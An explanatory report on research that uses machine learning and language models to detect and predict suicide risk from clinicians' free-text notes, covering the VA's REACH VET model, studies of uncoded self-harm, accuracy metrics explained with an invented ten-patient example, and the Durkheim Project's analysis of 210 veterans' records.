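# Predicting Suicide Risk from Clinicians' Free-Text Notes

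## What are clinicians' notes, and why search them for suicide risk?

Researchers in medical informatics train computer programs on the notes that doctors, nurses and therapists write about their patients in ordinary sentences, then use the programs to estimate which patients will later attempt suicide or die by it. Much of this work comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose health system treats about six million people a year. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reports 39 suicides per 100,000 person-years among users of VA care, against 18 among American adults who never served. The VA also has two things this research needs, integrated records for all its patients and death-certificate data to match with them (McCarthy, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*). Researchers use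 the death certificates to identify for the program which patients died by suicide.

### What the record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file a health service keeps on a patient. Part of it is structured data, which consists of fixed fields for details such as age, diagnosis codes, prescriptions and visits. Clinicians fill these in by choosing from a menu or ticking a box, and a computer can count the entries straight away. The rest is mostly free text, such as admission notes, nursing notes, therapists' accounts of sessions, and letters between psychiatrists and family doctors. In *Identifying Predictors of Suicide in Severe Mental Illness*, Senior, Burghart and colleagues (2020) describe such notes as the main day-to-day record of a patient's dealings with mental health services.

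Clinicians write notes for each other. The night nurse needs to know what the day nurse saw, and a doctor who sends someone home needs to put the reason on file. In *Predicting the Risk of Suicide by Analyzing the Text of Clinical Notes* (2014), Poulin, Shiner and colleagues counted between one and twelve notes for each day a VA patient came in, with the larger numbers during hospital stays. The notes also contained medication lists and other tables that software had pasted in, so they were not entirely free text.

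A diagnosis code for depression is the same for every patient who receives it. The clinician's note might add that the patient could not sit still, that he lost his job in the spring and no longer speaks to his daughter, and that the clinician was uneasy about letting him leave. Some of these problems, such as family discord, have their own codes, but those codes record only that the problem exists, not how bad it is or what the clinician thought of it.

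Clinicians also seem to prefer writing sentences to filling in forms. *Reviewing a Decade of Research Into Suicide and Related Behaviour* (Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues, 2020) covers studies of a large mental health service in south London, where staff completed very few of the optional questionnaires on suicidal thoughts. In one group of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders who died by suicide, only 43.6% had a fully completed risk assessment form. Senior and colleagues wanted to fill in a 17-item suicide risk calculator from the records of an English mental health service. Eight of the items were in structured fields, but the other nine, including past self-harm and a parent's suicide, were only in free text.

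Notes also have gaps. One of Senior's team read the full records of 57 patients and found no level of schooling for 15 of them, presumably because nobody had needed to write it down. A person who never comes in has no notes at all. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) cites a VA report showing that 49.6% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had not received VA health care or benefits.

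### Why asking the patient is not enough

The usual way to find out whether someone is suicidal is to ask, but for two reasons this works less well than one would hope.

The first is that many people do not tell anyone they are suicidal. Poulin and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that only about 30% of patients who attempt suicide disclose their suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan). *Identifying and Predicting Intentional Self-Harm in Electronic Health Record Clinical Notes*, from 2020, repeats the figure as "less than a third". A newer meta-analysis by Hallford and colleagues, summarised in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, estimated that fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone. Disclosure rates were lower in studies of people who had died by suicide than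 in community samples.

Individual studies vary widely around that figure. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 48% of adults with suicidal ideation had kept it to themselves. In *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, which covered 100 adolescents, 75% of those with a history of ideation had told at least one person. Much of this variation probably comes from asking different questions. Telling a sister is different from telling a doctor, and people who have died cannot report whom they told. So 30% is best read as a low estimate that applies only to people who went on to attempt suicide. It is safer to say that, in general, fewer than half disclose, which is still a serious problem for any method that relies on asking.

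Screening data from the VA are consistent with this. McCarthy reports that patients who answered yes to a standard questionnaire item on suicidal thoughts had a higher risk of suicide, but 72% of the suicides occurred among patients who had answered no. Some of these patients will have hidden their suicidal thoughts. Others may have had none when they answered, since suicidal states can develop quickly.

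The second reason is that suicidal thoughts are common, and most people who disclose them never attempt suicide. In a 2025–2026 survey of 2,636 veterans, 13.4% reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks and 4.9% reported an attempt, though the two figures may cover different periods (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Disclosure does indicate higher risk, but the difference is far too small to sort patients by on its own. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* found that patients with ideation recorded at a risk evaluation had 1.63 times the risk of suicide over the following year, after adjustment for other factors.

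Researchers are interested in prediction because the answer to the direct question can miss many of the people at risk and pick out many who are not. The rest of the record may hold weaker signs that together indicate risk.

### Three outcomes and two tasks

Suicidal ideation, attempts and deaths are different outcomes that occur at very different rates, and a program that predicts one well may predict another badly. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes a study of about 20 million outpatient visits by nearly three million Americans. The researchers found 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 deaths by suicide in the 90 days after a visit, or roughly twenty attempts for each death.

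Data on the three also come from different sources. Researchers usually learn of deaths from death certificates. They learn of attempts from diagnosis codes and staff reports, so an attempt that no clinician heard about is recorded as no attempt. They learn of ideation only if somebody has mentioned it. The term "suicidal behavior" can blur these distinctions, since *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* (Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2019) defines it to include thoughts and plans as well as acts.

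A second distinction causes more confusion. Detection means finding suicidal thoughts or acts that a record already mentions. Prediction means estimating the chance of an attempt or a death after the notes were written. Take an invented sentence from a note:

> Denies suicidal thoughts today, but lost his job in March, is sleeping at his brother's and sees no point in planning past the summer; father died by suicide.

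Detection means deciding whether this sentence records suicidal ideation in this patient. A program that searches for the stem "suicid", to catch both "suicidal" and "suicide", finds it twice and is wrong both times, because the first mention is a denial and the second concerns the father. Bittar and colleagues identify both problems, along with mentions that the clinician hedged. The remark about the summer is harder to classify. It may express ideation in other words, and Velupillai and colleagues found real notes that did so with phrases such as "go to sleep and not wake up". Two careful readers could disagree about the remark, but all the evidence is on the page, and researchers can check the program against human readers' judgments.

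Prediction means estimating whether this man will attempt suicide within a set period, such as the next 90 days. No reader can tell that from the sentence, so researchers have to wait, or take an old note and look up what happened. The lost job and the father's death may be useful evidence for prediction, even though neither is a suicidal thought. A program could be excellent at detecting suicidal ideation in notes and nearly useless at predicting attempts, because many people with recorded ideation never attempt suicide and many who do attempt it have no ideation on record.

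Some studies cover both detection and prediction, including *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues, 2025). The VA lists a tool for each task. One searches notes from its post-traumatic stress clinics for signs of suicidal ideation, and the other, REACH VET, predicts suicide deaths.

### Ten imaginary patients

Studies in this field report nearly every result as one of a few numbers, which a small example can define. Suppose a program reads the notes of ten patients and gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. The clinic flags everyone who scores 0.50 or above. Ninety days later, a researcher looks up which patients attempted suicide.

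| Patient | Score | Flagged? | Attempted suicide within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.66 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 0.53 | Yes | No |
| F | 0.44 | No | Yes |
| G | 0.31 | No | No |
| H | 0.22 | No | No |
| I | 0.15 | No | No |
| J | 0.06 | No | No |

**Sensitivity** is the share of people with the outcome whom the program flags. Four patients attempted suicide and the program flagged three of them, so sensitivity is 75%. (Computer scientists call this recall. Some papers report its complement, the false negative rate, which here is 25%.)

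**Specificity** is the share of people without the outcome whom the program leaves alone: four of six, or 67%.

**Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Three of the five flagged people did, so PPV is 60%.

All three would change if the clinic moved its cut-off, but the **AUC** would not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the four patients who attempted suicide with each of the six who did not gives 24 pairs. The patient who attempted suicide has the higher score in all but three of them (D against C, F against C, and F against E), so the AUC is 21/24, or about 0.88.

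Four attempts among ten patients would be an extraordinarily high proportion in any real clinic. Proportions like this usually come from a **case-control study**, in which researchers first collect people who had the outcome (the cases) and then choose people who did not (the controls), in a ratio they set. When the outcome is this rare, that saves reading millions of records. The ratio doesn't change sensitivity, specificity or AUC on average, as long as the controls are typical of the people the program would score. It does change PPV. Adding another thousand controls like C, E, G, H, I and J would sharply lower PPV without making the program any worse.

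A program can memorise the outcomes of the patients it was trained on, so a fair test uses other patients. **Cross-validation** is a way to do this when there are few patients. With these ten, a researcher could train the program on eight and score the other two, then repeat with a different pair held out each time. After five rounds, every patient has a score from a version of the program that was not trained on them.

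### How REACH VET computes its score

Notes have to compete with what a health service can already do without them, and at the VA that means REACH VET. Since 2017 this programme has ranked patients by suicide risk from structured data alone. Its first version was a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum with a final step that turns the sum into a probability:

$$z = -6.63 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{61}x_{61}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

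Each $x$ is a fact from the record, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or the number of recent emergency visits, and each $w$ is a fixed weight. The clinical facts come from the two years before the calculation, and the forecast covers the next 30 days (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025, *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*).

The weights themselves appear in slides from the Veterans Health Administration (2017), the VA's health-care arm. A depression diagnosis in the past 24 months adds 0.38 to the sum. A psychiatric discharge in the past month adds 0.61, and a suicide attempt in the past six months adds 0.46. A patient with all three has 1.45 more than an otherwise identical patient with none, which multiplies the odds by $e^{1.45}$, or a little over four. (The real gap would probably be wider, since the model has further entries for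 the same events over other periods.)

Each weight reflects what a fact adds to the score once the other sixty are included, so the weights are not a list of causes. For example, a record of homelessness slightly lowers the score, by 0.12, though nobody thinks homelessness protects people. According to the slides, the method is valuable for finding people at risk rather than risk factors.

The VA's first attempt used 381 variables, which were later cut to 61. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped to shorten the list, told Government Executive that accuracy rises as variables are added, then levels off, and eventually falls. It falls because of overfitting, in which the model starts to fit quirks of its training patients that do not hold for new ones. According to McCarthy, the team used cross-validation to decide how many variables to keep, and then a penalised regression, which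 shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero, to decide which.

Each month the VA computes the score for everyone who has used its care in the past two years. It then selects the top 0.1% at each of 141 facilities, somewhat over 6,000 people nationally, and asks their clinicians to review their care and contact them (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*). According to the 2017 slides, clinicians had already identified only 30% of this group as at high risk.

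In June 2025 the VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes 650 predictors and an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and leaves out race and ethnicity. The old model added 0.58 for being white, more than it added for a suicide attempt in the past six months.

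Research on notes has mostly used the older score, REACH VET, as its benchmark, sometimes by building it into the study design. In *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026) took veterans who had died by suicide and sought five living controls for each, from the same facility and with the same REACH VET percentile. (They describe the score as a 12-month risk, but the 30 days that Meerwijk and colleagues give fits better with the month-by-month data behind the original model.) Within such a matched group, REACH VET can hardly distinguish cases from controls, so its AUC would be close to 0.5. If a program that reads the notes reaches 0.60, either it is using information that the structured score lacks, or the matching left some other difference between cases and controls.

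## What can a program find in notes that diagnosis codes miss?

Programs that read notes have had their best results in detection. Diagnosis codes are easy to search, but clinicians describe a great deal of self-harm in their notes without entering a code for it.

### How much the codes miss

The most careful recent estimate comes from the VA. In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.33 million veterans, a random quarter of those with at least two years in the system, and found a self-harm code for 1.85% of them. They estimate that patients with a code make up only 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%) of everyone whose record mentions self-harm in codes or notes.

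Reviewers couldn't read all 1.3 million charts to get that number, because a single veteran's notes often ran past 500,000 lines and each person took between 25 minutes and two hours to review. A program first used structured data alone to estimate every uncoded veteran's probability of past self-harm. It learned to distinguish veterans with a self-harm code from those without one, but treated the uncoded veterans' history as unknown instead of assuming that they had never harmed themselves. Four reviewers then searched the notes of 97 uncoded veterans, one at each percentage point of probability from 1% to 97%.

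If the program's probabilities had been right, about 48 of the 97 would have had self-harm in their notes. The reviewers found 39. The team therefore lowered every probability $p$ by the same step on the log-odds scale:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+c)}}, \qquad c = -0.54$$

This correction multiplies each person's odds by 0.58, so a probability of 50% becomes 37%. The corrected probabilities for all the uncoded veterans add up to about 80,600 people, compared with 24,625 who have a code.

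The weak point of this estimate is its reliance on 97 charts. Only 24 of them belonged to veterans with probabilities under 25%, the range that includes most of the 1.3 million, so misreading a few of those charts could change the total considerably. The definition of self-harm is also broad. It covers acts without any wish to die, at any time in up to twenty years, and the 39 include people who had punched walls or doors, which the reviewers argued about. Still, even at the top of the confidence interval, more than two thirds of documented self-harm has no code.

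Earlier studies found lower figures. Adekkanattu, Furmanchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Personal and Family History of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, read notes from three American medical centres. Among patients with a documented history, 1 of 45 in New York, 9 of 97 in Chicago and 5 of 64 in Florida had a matching code by the date of the note. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Phenotyping from Clinical Notes in Safety-Net Psychiatric Hospital*, cite a 2015 primary-care study that put the share at 3%. The VA figure is probably higher in part because Kumar's team counted a code from any point in the two decades. The older American coding system, ICD-9, also had no code for a past history of suicidal behaviour.

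Some of the undercoding follows from the rules. A code for an injury or poisoning has to state whether it was an accident, an assault or self-harm, and when the notes leave the intent unclear, the event often goes down as an accident. Kumar and colleagues add a financial reason: VA hospitals receive money per enrolled patient, not per service, so they gain less from thorough coding. (The VA does not monitor suicide risk by codes alone. Its staff also fill in a standard report on suicidal behaviour and overdoses.)

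A program that reads notes can find cases that diagnosis codes miss, but codes are more often right when they do appear. In *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* (2018), chart reviewers confirmed suicidal behaviour in 76% of the women whom codes had identified. The researchers also drew a random sample of 5,880 women without such codes and ran a program on any of their notes that mentioned suicide-related terms. The program flagged 486 women. Reviewers confirmed suicidal behaviour in 146 of them (30%), and the other 340 were false alarms.

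### The Vanderbilt search engine

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Bejan and colleagues treated detection as a search problem, and in 2022 they published a search of more than 200 million notes. The difficulty with any such search is knowing what to type, since clinicians have many ways of writing about suicide. Walsh (2023), in *Scalable Incident Detection via Natural Language Processing and Probabilistic Language Models*, describes how a later version of the system took its search terms from the notes themselves:

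1. The team trained language models on unlabelled notes. One of them, word2vec, learns from which words tend to occur near each other. The result was an embedding for each word or short phrase, meaning a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Starting from a few obvious expressions, the program ranked all the others by how close their embeddings were. A person picked the relevant ones from the top of the list, these became new starting points, and the cycle repeated until the team had a full query.
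3. The program joined all of a patient's notes from one calendar day into a single document and scored its similarity to the query. An expression counts for more if it occurs often that day and rarely in other documents. The standard weight is $f \times \ln(N/n)$, where $f$ is how often the expression occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain it.
4. The team read the top 20 results of each run and adjusted the query.

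To test the ranking quickly, the team used diagnosis codes as weak labels, which Walsh calls a "silver standard". These codes are wrong fairly often. The codes for a suicide attempt had a PPV of 58% in ICD-9 and 85% in its successor, ICD-10, so measuring the search's accuracy required reading the charts.

In the 2022 study, Bejan's team checked the 200 highest-ranked patients by hand. The AUC was 98.6 for ideation and 97.3 for attempts, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Among these patients, then, the program nearly always ranked real cases above false ones. We can infer almost nothing from these scores about lower-ranked patients, such as one in 40,000th place whose only attempt a nurse described in words the query didn't include.

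Suppose 10,000 patients in the records have a documented attempt, and 190 of them are in the top 200. PPV for the top 200 is then 95%, but sensitivity at that cut-off is 1.9%. A researcher who reads only those 200 charts can calculate the PPV but not the sensitivity.

The later system had a better test. Walsh and his colleagues divided the scores into bands of five points, used the codes to work out how many charts each band required, and had people read charts from across the whole range. Their sample had 89,428 patients. At a cut-off of 25 (scores can run into the hundreds), the search had a sensitivity of 93% for suicide attempts and a PPV of 63%. That PPV is lower than the earlier 97.3%, but the result is far more useful because it includes an estimate of what the search missed. The method did much worse on sleep-related behaviours, with a sensitivity of 57% and a PPV of 33%. Walsh attributes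 the gap partly to how well clinicians document each kind of event.

### Programs that read words in context

Before language models, researchers wrote rules by hand to search notes. In *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues (2018) used rules to find ideation in psychiatric records from south London, and combined rules with machine learning to find attempts. Adekkanattu and colleagues report that sensitivity was 88% for ideation and 98% for attempts, so rules can find most cases when researchers write them for one hospital's records.

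More recent work mostly reports **F1**, which combines PPV and sensitivity in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{PPV} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{PPV} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The clinic with ten imaginary patients had a PPV of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A large gap between PPV and sensitivity pulls F1 towards the lower value. A program that is always right when it flags someone, but finds only a tenth of the cases, has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

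A study at a public psychiatric hospital in Houston shows why researchers prefer F1 to plain accuracy. Li and colleagues had psychiatrists label 500 admission evaluations for ideation, attempts, self-injury without intent to die, and exposure to another person's suicide. Only 22 notes mentioned such exposure, so a program that labeled every note negative would be right 95.6% of the time but have an F1 of zero. Two of the four language models they trained had an F1 of zero for exposure. The best model reached 0.86 for both ideation and attempts, where it had hundreds of training examples.

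*Explainable Suicide Phenotyping from Initial Psychiatric Evaluation Notes* tested newer OpenAI models on the Houston notes. These included o1 and o3-mini, which generate written reasoning before an answer. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt and did not train the models further. The best F1 was 0.90. The models also generated a justification for each label, which a clinician could check against the note.

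Most hospitals cannot send notes to an outside company, so other teams have run smaller models on their own computers. In *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*, Wiest, Verhees and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 100 admission notes from a psychiatric ward in Dresden. The best, a version adapted to German, had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 91.8% when the prompt included three invented examples. But its sensitivity depended heavily on the prompt. It was 42.6% when the researchers simply asked whether the patient was suicidal, and 17.0% when they had the model explain itself first and then answer from its own explanation. The team compared fifteen combinations of model and prompt on the same 100 notes, so the best one would probably do worse on new notes.

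*Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, by Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues, describes the largest project, which uses BIFAP, a Spanish database of more than 2 billion free-text records from 30 million patients. The team used over 70 search patterns to find texts that might concern suicide. A language model proposed a label for each text (death by suicide, attempt, ideation or unrelated), and experts checked 5,040 of them. In the finished system, a fast model labels most texts and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model or a person. Preliminary F1 scores are 0.968 for suicide deaths and 0.931 for ideation.

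Those scores are excellent, but they may be too high, because an expert who sees a proposed label may accept a doubtful one. The system also leaves 9% of cases as uncertain, which is too many for people to read at this scale. The team has not yet tested whether the system does better than diagnosis codes.

Most of these F1 scores come from test sets that researchers filled with notes likely to mention suicide, because a purely random sample would waste the experts' time. In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, a 2026 Oxford study by Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, a small language model picked out candidate notes and experts labelled 1,352 of them. Google's larger Gemma 3 model, running inside the health service's own system, then reached an F1 of 0.92 for whether a note described an act of self-harm. The experts never saw the acts that the small model overlooked,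 so the 0.92 doesn't account for those misses, a limitation it partly shares with the Vanderbilt top 200.

F1 also falls as the outcome becomes rarer. About 30% of the Oxford notes described an act. If only 2% did, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 38% and an F1 of 0.54. The real drop would probably be smaller, because many ordinary notes are easy for any program to classify correctly.

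### Common reading errors

Negation is the oldest problem in searching notes for suicidal terms. Rule-based programs look for words such as "no" or "denies" near the term, but this fails when sentences are complicated. Wiest and colleagues give the example "suicidal intent (not) clearly ruled out", where adding "not" means that the patient may still be suicidal.

Timing is harder to judge than negation, even for people. In Oxford, two experts agreed well on whether a note described self-harm (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on when it happened (0.71). Gemma's F1 was 0.79 for acts in the past 90 days, 0.51 for older ones and 0.39 when the date was unclear. It tended to classify "a few weeks ago" as not recent, and it sometimes classified an old, dated act as recent because the clinician sounded worried at the time of writing. An older type of model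 that Kormilitzin and colleagues trained on labelled notes did slightly better than Gemma when the task was only to detect recent self-harm.

In Chicago, Adekkanattu and colleagues' rule-based program got the timing of events wrong for a different reason. It looked for words that mark an event as past, but clinicians there often wrote only a date next to "suicide attempt".

A program also has to work out whose suicide the note is about. Adekkanattu's team treated family history as a separate task and wrote rules that searched for a family word near the suicidal term. In Chicago, those rules had a recall of only 0.44. GatorTron, a language model trained on clinical text, found 51 of the 57 Chicago patients with a family history. It had an advantage because it was tuned on notes from each hospital, while the rules were written for New York. Mentions of friends are easier to miss than mentions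 of relatives, and the Houston models often failed to detect phrases such as "friend attempted suicide".

Abbreviations cause a related confusion. "SA" in a psychiatric note can mean suicide attempt, substance abuse, or sexual assault, and many patients have a history of more than one. A keyword search cannot distinguish these meanings. A model that uses the surrounding words is more likely to identify the right one, though a line such as "hx SA, MDD" would be ambiguous even to a human reader.

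Template wording and text copied from old notes can also mislead a program. Gemma sometimes misclassified standard wording from a risk assessment template as a report of an actual act. Clinicians copy old notes forward, so one overdose from 2015 can appear in dozens of later entries and look like dozens of events. Counting mentions doesn't solve this. Adekkanattu's team labelled each note by majority vote among its mentions, so a pasted "no history of suicide attempt" that appears twice would outvote one sentence describing the attempt.

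All these programs are judged against human readers, who also make mistakes. For 11 of the 39 veterans who Kumar's reviewers agreed had documented self-harm, at least one of the four reviewers missed evidence, despite having search tools and far more time than a clinician gets.

### What the notes never contained

A sensitivity of 92% in these studies means that the program found 92% of what human readers found in the same notes, not 92% of the self-harm that took place. If a patient hides his intent, the clinician will record that he denied suicidal thoughts, and even the best reader will report a denial. If a doctor treats a broken wrist without asking how it happened, the note will not include the cause.

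Walsh points out that American health systems often do not share records, so an overdose treated at one hospital may be missing from another's notes. Sometimes the patient mentions it later. Kumar's reviewers found several suicide attempts from before veterans joined the VA that were recorded only because the veterans had told a clinician about them.

Conversely, some veterans had a high estimated probability of self-harm based on their coded injuries, poisonings and psychiatric diagnoses, but no self-harm in their notes. They may never have harmed themselves, or they may have done so without anyone recognising it. Chart review cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot confirm cases missing from both the codes and the notes.

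### Better outcome labels for prediction

Detection also matters for prediction, because forecasting studies rely heavily on codes to identify who later attempted suicide. If codes capture about a quarter of attempts, about three quarters of the people who attempted suicide are counted as controls.

If a model flags 200 patients and 60 of them later attempt suicide, its true PPV is 30%. If diagnosis codes record 23% of those attempts, researchers will see about 14 and report a PPV of 7%. The missing labels also harm training, because the model learns to give low scores to people it should flag.

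Some patients also seem more likely than others to get a code, which makes the problem worse because the model then partly learns who gets coded. When Kumar's team assumed that coding was random, their program estimated that 1.65% of the uncoded veterans had harmed themselves. When they let the chance of a code vary between types of patient, the estimate was 8.77%, and a correction based on chart review lowered it to 6.18%.

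One remedy is to replace the diagnosis codes with a detection program's output. *Using Machine Learning Imputed Outcomes to Assess Drug-Dependent Risk of Self-Harm*, from 2021, did this for people with bipolar disorder, though it inferred the missing events from billing data rather than notes. Programs that read notes could supply better labels for suicide attempts, but they would add less for deaths, which researchers already get from death certificates.

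Prediction depends on dates, which these programs handle worst. In the Oxford test, Gemma missed a quarter of the recent acts. If a program labels an old attempt as new, a forecasting model can appear to predict an event that its input notes already describe.

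## What did an early study of 210 veterans' notes do and find?

The Durkheim Project was an early attempt to predict suicide from clinicians' notes. It used deaths as its outcome, so it did not depend on diagnosis codes to identify cases. The aim was a dashboard that would show clinicians each patient's risk level as green, yellow or red. Poulin and colleagues published the results in 2014, but *Durkheim Project Data Analysis Report*, by their co-author Vepstas (2013), gives the fullest account of the method.

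DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, provided the initial funding, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services, also gave a grant. DARPA's *Detection and Computational Analysis of Psychological Signals* describes a programme to measure general psychological health, short of a diagnosis, from everyday data such as speech, sleep and online behaviour. According to Thompson's *The Durkheim Project*, the programme as a whole concerned post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and this team worked on suicide. Medical records were the first phase of the team's work. Thompson, Poulin and Bryan (2014), in *Predicting military and veteran suicide risk*, describe plans to score the Facebook posts of veterans who opted in, and later to alert a clinician or a chosen friend when a post suggested high risk.

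### Three groups of veterans

The team began with a random sample of 100 VA patients who died by suicide in 2009. Thirty of them had not used any VA health care in the year before they died, so the team had no notes to study and excluded them. The other 70 became the suicide group, and their notes cover the 365 days up to the day before death.

Poulin and colleagues then chose two control groups of 70 living patients each. One group had no mental health visits and represented ordinary patients at lower risk, while the other had spent time on a psychiatric ward and represented those at high risk. The team matched both groups to the suicide cases on age, sex, hospital and disability status, which largely determines what care a veteran can get from the VA.

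| Group | Patients | Notes per patient | Words per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mental health care | 70 | 27 | 2,219 |
| Died by suicide | 69 | 61 | 5,079 |
| Psychiatric inpatients | 70 | 77 | 6,648 |

These figures are from Vepstas, who counts 69 people in the suicide group, while the article counts 70. Neither document explains the difference. Both report 4,243 notes for the group, so perhaps the seventieth person had no notes.

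The notes were also incomplete. None was longer than 1,024 characters, or very roughly 170 words, and some stopped in the middle of a word. Vepstas attributes this to technical problems with the VA's data systems. A line about a flu vaccine would fit within that limit, but a long psychiatric evaluation would lose everything after its opening paragraphs.

### From word counts to rules

The program treated each patient's notes as a bag of words, recording only how often each word occurred. Nobody corrected the spelling or merged singulars with plurals, so the notes yielded 24,860 different words, many of them typing errors or abbreviations for clinics and tests.

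Next, the program turned each count into a true-or-false statement about the patient by comparing it with a threshold, usually the word's average count across patients. If "PTSD" occurs twice per patient on average, the statement is "PTSD occurs more than twice". The team also tried two or three thresholds per word, mostly with worse results.

This left tens of thousands of statements for a comparison of about 140 people, so the program kept the 3,000 with the highest mutual information. That is a measure of how much more often a statement $w$ and membership of a group $g$ occur together than they would by coincidence:

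$$\text{MI} = \log_2 \frac{p(g,w)}{p(g)\,p(w)}$$

Suppose 50% of the patients died by suicide, and 20% of all patients have an above-average count of the word "agitation" in their notes. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 10% of patients to be in both groups, and the score would be $\log_2 1 = 0$. If 15% are in both, the score is $\log_2 (15/10)$, or about 0.6.

A system called MOSES then built rules from the remaining statements by a process modelled on evolution. It started with a simple rule, varied its words and its use of "and", "or" and "not", and kept the versions that best sorted the training patients. It also combined parts of successful rules. When the scores stopped improving, it tried a more complex rule, continuing until it reached a perfect score or ran out of time.

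Vepstas prints one finished rule, which uses 23 words. If the counts are whole numbers, it assigns a patient to the suicide group when at least one of the following is true:

- The notes contain any of these words, even once: "lowest", "nystagmus" (a flickering of the eyes), "olanzapine" (an antipsychotic drug), "overdose", "prescribe", "superficial", "weapons" or "withdrawal".
- The notes contain "stomach" but never "bring" or "sat", with "high" at most once and "minutes" at most twice.
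- The notes contain "concern", "evidence", "increasing" or "restricted", or else "moderate" at least twice. They must also contain "amounts", "system" or "view", or else "albuterol" (an asthma drug) at least twice. Finally, "stomach" and "surrogate" must not both appear.

(The printed rule counts "moderate" only if "prescribe" is absent. That condition has no effect, because a single "prescribe" already puts the patient in the suicide group.)

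Vepstas paraphrases only part of the third route, so a reader could easily miss how little the first route requires. A note that read "no weapons in the home" would be enough to put a patient in the suicide group.

A different random starting point produces a different rule, so the team could combine many rules by majority vote. They tested the results with cross-validation in five rounds. They usually repeated this for 100 models and reported the average, so they trained 500 models for each setting they tried.

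### How often the program was right

The models that used single words were right about 59% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 46% to 65%. Guessing between two groups of equal size would be right 50% of the time.

Word pairs raised the average to 64%, with a range of 52% to 69%. A pair could be two neighbouring words or two words with one word between them, so "big red balloon" yields "big red", "red balloon" and "big balloon". Adding every possible pair didn't help, and the average rose only when the team used just the pairs containing a word that already distinguished the groups. Adding structured data, such as prescriptions and admissions, improved the score by only fractions of a percentage point.

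To sort patients into the three risk levels, Poulin and colleagues combined two yes-or-no classifiers. The first picked out patients who resembled the group without mental health care. The second picked out those who resembled the suicide group, and everyone else went into the psychiatric group. This combination was right 65% of the time on average and 67% at best. A few months later, Thompson and colleagues reported these figures as 67% and 70%. Guessing among three equal groups would be right 33% of the time, so these results are further above chance than the two-group scores, though part of the task was telling psychiatric inpatients from people who had received no mental health care.

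Vepstas also gives the full test results for one model:

| | Classified as control | Classified as suicide case |
|---|---|---|
| Controls (70) | 43 | 27 |
| Died by suicide (69) | 22 | 47 |

The model correctly flagged 47 of the 69 people who died by suicide, a sensitivity of 68%, and wrongly flagged 27 of the 70 controls. A similar model was 97% accurate on the patients it was trained on, so there was a lot of overfitting.

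It is unclear who these controls were. The table's caption describes them as psychiatric inpatients, but its row and column labels describe them as the patients without mental health care. Both groups had 70 members, so the totals don't show which is right. Single rules built with the same settings averaged only 53% against the psychiatric inpatients, which makes the labels a little more believable than the caption. But the model in the table combined ten rules and was among the best Vepstas found, so it could also have done unusually well on the harder comparison, against the psychiatric inpatients.

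### What the word lists contain

Vepstas lists the words that one model used to tell the suicide group from the psychiatric inpatients. A psychiatrist might have suggested some of the words that counted towards suicide, such as "worthlessness", "despondent" and "turmoil". The same list contains "cahnge", "wtih", "consistantly", "shave", "when" and "Lipitor", a cholesterol drug. "Tuscon" looks like a misspelling of Tucson, and "STVHCS" is probably the South Texas Veterans Health Care System.

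The team had matched patients by hospital, so a hospital's name should be about as common among controls as among cases. A misspelled city name more likely comes from one clinician's typing, or from the notes of one or two patients. Vepstas accepts that a typing error in one patient's record is very unlikely to help classify anyone else. He also warns against discarding words because they look irrelevant. His example is "albuterol", which seems to concern only asthma but which he says has a well-known association with suicide risk.

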